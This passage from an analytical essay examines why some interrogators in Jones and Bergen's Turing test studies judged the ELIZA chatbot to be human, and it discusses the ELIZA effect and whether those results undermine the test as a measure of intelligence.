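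The last explanation is that some interrogators thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model, so it was more likely to be a human who was being difficult on purpose. This idea had some basis, because some human witnesses on the public website did troll interrogators by pretending to be an AI.

A made-up example shows how a suspicious interrogator could reach this conclusion. Suppose she starts out 70 percent sure that the witness is an AI. She thinks a modern AI would talk this oddly in 2 percent of games, and a human in 5 percent, mostly by trolling. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the witness is human is then

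0.30 × 0.05 / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.02) ≈ 52 percent.

Suppose she also knows that one in ten of the machines is an old rule-based chatbot that always talks like this. The same calculation then gives about 15 percent. Her reasoning was fine in both cases, but in the first she was wrong about which machines were in the game.

The 2025 study contains clearer examples of this reasoning. Jones and Bergen published four games against ELIZA along with the interrogators' reasons and confidence. One interrogator remarked that an AI cannot be unhelpful. The four interrogators reported 100, 99, 69 and 26 percent confidence in their verdicts. The one at 26 percent could easily have been guessing, but the two at 99 and 100 percent probably were not.

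Interrogators in that study also mentioned sarcasm and rudeness, and in another published game one interrogator took ELIZA's hostility as a human trait. The therapist script probably explains these impressions, since a reply such as "I am not interested in names" sounds hostile from a stranger in a chat.

These are selected examples, so we can't tell from them how many people reasoned this way. People also don't always know why they made a decision. Sorting the reasons into categories is difficult too. In the 2024 test on Prolific, the two people who did it agreed on only about half of their labels.

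### The majority who recognized ELIZA

ELIZA did not fool most interrogators. Jones and Bergen report that those on Prolific who identified it as a machine mostly cited unnatural responses and a lack of contextual awareness, such as replies unrelated to what came before. ELIZA also has no life story. Interrogators in the public test often mentioned a plausible backstory when they correctly judged a person to be human, but they rarely gave this reason for a machine.

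One interrogator, who correctly judged ELIZA to be an AI with 67 percent confidence, complained that the witness had made no effort to seem human and that its responses were odd. Other interrogators took much the same behavior as evidence that the witness was human. Their interpretations depended on how they expected an AI to behave.

Jones and Bergen's list of reasons for "AI" verdicts includes being too formal and too informal, knowing too much and too little, and being too polite and too rude. ELIZA's unhelpfulness therefore could not have convinced every interrogator that it was human, and it evidently didn't convince most of them.

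### First games on the public website

If people judge ELIZA human because it doesn't resemble the AI they expect, playing against modern language models might make this mistake more common. The public website allows a rough test of this because it revealed the witness's identity after every game, which gave returning players some idea of how its machines usually talked.

The results fit this explanation. In the final version of the study, ELIZA passed in 15 percent of the 39 games that were an interrogator's first, compared with 22 percent of all 171 games, which implies a pass rate of about 24 percent in later games. Jones and Bergen had expected machines to do better against beginners, and most of the weaker GPT-4 prompts did. The November prompt, for example, passed in 43 percent of first games but only 31 percent overall. Interrogators generally became better at recognizing AI witnesses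 with practice, but ELIZA seems to have passed more often after their first game.

But 15 percent of 39 games is only six. Three more "human" verdicts would have raised ELIZA's first-game rate to 23 percent and removed nearly all of the difference. A rough calculation that treats the games as independent suggests that a gap this large between first and later games would occur by chance about one time in four.

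The result in the study's first version was even less certain. Jones and Bergen give ELIZA's first-game pass rate as 16 percent of 32 games in a table but 13 percent in the text, a difference of one game.

Beginners may also differ in other ways from people who chose to keep playing, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Experience on the website can't be necessary for the mistake, because ELIZA passed just as often in the Prolific test, where everyone played only once. Those participants could have formed their expectations by using ChatGPT or reading about it, but we can't tell from the first-game scores whether they did.

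### What "ELIZA effect" means

People use the name for at least three different reactions:

- Someone knows that ELIZA is a program but feels that it understands them, as Weizenbaum's secretary seems to have done.
- Someone thinks ELIZA is a person because it converses like one, as some of Weizenbaum's subjects apparently did in 1966.
- Someone thinks ELIZA is a person because it converses badly, and they believe an AI would do better.

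The last reaction was hardly possible in the 1960s, when nobody had a better chatbot to compare ELIZA with.

Sources differ on whom to credit for the name "ELIZA effect." *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) attributes it to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who discussed the effect in a 1995 book. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites both Hofstadter and a 1984 book by the sociologist Sherry Turkle, who helped popularize the term.

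Hofstadter defined the ELIZA effect as people's tendency to read far more understanding into computer-generated strings of symbols than is warranted. His example was a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU" after a transaction. A naive customer might think the machine is grateful, but it is only displaying stored text. Turkle described a more general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Neither definition requires anyone to mistake the program for a person.

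More recent descriptions of the ELIZA effect vary. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) applies the term to people who assign thoughts and feelings to a chatbot even though they know it is software, a description that fits the secretary well. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* includes attributions of consciousness in the effect. Jones and Bergen describe it as people attributing human characteristics to even very simple systems.

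By that broad definition, every "human" verdict on ELIZA is an instance of the ELIZA effect, whatever the interrogator's reason. ELIZA's 22 percent pass rate on Prolific would then directly measure the effect under the test's conditions.

The experiment can't measure what happened to the secretary, however. An interrogator who judges ELIZA human doesn't know that it is a program, so the verdict can't be a case of someone feeling understood by what they know is a machine. An interrogator could also identify ELIZA as a program and still feel that it was a good listener. The experiment would record this as a failure for ELIZA, because interrogators only had to decide whether the witness was human.

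Hofstadter's definition also doesn't fit the "too bad to be AI" verdicts well. Those interrogators chose "human" because they noticed that the replies showed little understanding. Their mistake was overestimating other machines rather than ELIZA.

The remarks about sarcasm are harder to classify. ELIZA has no attitude toward the user, so anyone who finds it sarcastic is reading an intention into a template. Weizenbaum's imagined patient similarly explained an odd reply by assuming that the psychiatrist had a purpose in asking about boats. But the patient's explanation is flattering, while the interrogator assumes the other person is being rude.

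The setting is another reason to doubt that the two groups reacted in the same way. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* argues that the narrow therapy scenario was crucial to the original effect. Turkle observed that many users avoided questions that would confuse ELIZA. She thought they wanted to keep up the illusion that it could respond to them. Interrogators in San Diego had no therapy scenario, and their job was to break the illusion. Some still judged ELIZA human, which suggests that something other than a willingness to play along led them to that verdict.

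In 2023, Jones and Bergen concluded that the ELIZA effect remains powerful "even among participants who are familiar with" current AI systems. If the "too bad" explanation is right, "even" is misleading, because familiarity with modern AI is part of the reason interrogators mistook ELIZA for a human. When Jones and Bergen analyzed whether knowledge about language models helps interrogators, they pooled the results for all the witnesses. A more direct test would check whether the people who know most about these models are especially likely to make this mistake about ELIZA.

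The published reasons fit this explanation better than they fit Weizenbaum's account of emotional involvement. They don't show what share of ELIZA's "human" verdicts it explains, and some of the rest were probably guesses.

### Humans mistaken for AI

In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, interrogators also made the opposite mistake, judging between 29 and 37 percent of the humans to be AI. Some writers call this the confederate effect, after the human participants in the Loebner Prize, who were called confederates.

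In one game from the Prolific test, an interrogator was 100 percent confident that a human witness was an AI because the replies were slow and the witness wouldn't name a specific place where they grew up. ELIZA was similarly evasive, but its evasiveness convinced other interrogators that it was human.

Jones and Bergen attribute the low human pass rate partly to what people think AI can do. If machines are bad at conversation, any sensible reply must come from a person, but as people come to expect more of AI, a sensible reply becomes weaker evidence and interrogators reject more humans. Jones and Bergen also suggest that players on the public website may have assumed that few humans were online, or may have especially disliked the idea of being deceived. The trolls who pretended to be AI presumably lowered the human score too.

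Rising expectations should therefore lead interrogators to judge more humans to be AI and more bad chatbots to be human. The scores don't show this trend so far. The human pass rate went up between the first public test and the student replication that Jones and Bergen published in 2025, while ELIZA's stayed about the same. The tests were only about two years apart and drew participants from different populations, so this is weak evidence against the explanation.

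In the three-party test, an interrogator who mistakes ELIZA for the human also mistakes the human for the machine, so some of ELIZA's wins may be due more to a dull or evasive human witness than to anything ELIZA did. The students were slightly better interrogators than the Prolific workers, and UC San Diego suggests this was because they could ask each other about campus life. A human witness who answers such a question well is hard to mistake for a machine, and ELIZA could only answer with a template.

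### Whether ELIZA discredits the test as a measure of intelligence

Critics have long used the ELIZA effect as an argument against the Turing test. Applied to the San Diego results, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the test measures intelligence, more intelligent machines should score higher, and a machine with almost no intelligence should score very low.
2. ELIZA has almost no intelligence.
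3. Interrogators judge ELIZA human in about a fifth of games, which is as often as GPT-3.5 in the public test and GPT-4o without a persona in the three-party test.
4. So the test does not measure intelligence, or measures it badly.

Few people would dispute the claim about ELIZA's intelligence, which rests on how the program works and not on how it scores.

ELIZA fooling some people is a smaller problem for the test than it sounds. Judges in the Prolific test also mistook a third of the real humans for machines, but they still gave a "human" verdict about three times as often to a person as to ELIZA. One verdict is weak evidence, but the difference is obvious over a hundred games. ELIZA also scores far below the best language models with a persona prompt.

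ELIZA's tie with GPT-4o is a bigger problem, because GPT-4o can do much more than ELIZA. One response is that the comparison is unfair. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, made this point about GPT-3.5 in a 2023 post quoted by The Independent. He wrote that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to try to pass as human, whereas ELIZA was "very much" designed to pass using our psychology. He may be wrong about ELIZA's purpose, since Shrager argues that Weizenbaum never meant it as a chatbot, but he is right that OpenAI wasn't trying to make ChatGPT pass as human.

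This defends the language models better than it defends the test, because it concedes that a model's score depends heavily on its manner.

A defender of the test can instead reject the first premise and argue that perhaps passing is evidence of intelligence, but failing is not evidence of its absence. A brilliant person who refused to chat would also do badly. On this view, the tie between ELIZA and GPT-4o proves little, because both failed. A counterexample would be an unintelligent machine that passes, and ELIZA has never come close to 50 percent. Jones and Bergen are more cautious and think the test provides neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of intelligence, and at best makes intelligence more or less probable.

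Turing also knew that people are easily fooled. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) cites his observation in the 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that we are less tempted to imagine intelligence in something when we can explain and predict its behavior. He still wanted average people as interrogators, not experts on machines. The paper argues that he expected experts to explain away any sign of intelligence, and that a machine's success with ordinary judges would mark a change in how the public sees machines. This answers the charge that Turing overlooked the problem, but the problem still weakens the test as a measure of intelligence.

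The interrogators' reasons are separate evidence about what the test measures. On Prolific, 43 percent of the reasons concerned linguistic style, 24 percent concerned social or emotional traits, and 10 percent concerned knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen had suggested, about a similar pattern in the public test, that interrogators may care more about style or that the models may already be intelligent enough that only style is left to judge.

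ELIZA's failures support the second interpretation, at least in part. Interrogators who identified the GPT models as machines mostly complained about a forced persona, excessive informality or a lack of personality, whereas those who identified ELIZA mostly complained that its replies were unnatural and ignored the context. ELIZA's failures are much closer to a lack of understanding. The test therefore seems to detect a severe lack of intelligence fairly well, but to be much less sensitive to differences among machines that can hold a coherent conversation.

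Jones and Bergen's conclusion became slightly more cautious. In October 2023 they wrote that the results support the claim that the test is "not a sensitive test of intelligence", but in the final version they claimed only "some support" for it. In 2025 they called ELIZA's success a "partial confirmation" of the critics' worry and described the test as one of humanlikeness. But the interrogators who picked ELIZA for being unhelpful were judging how little it resembled their idea of an AI rather than how humanlike it was.
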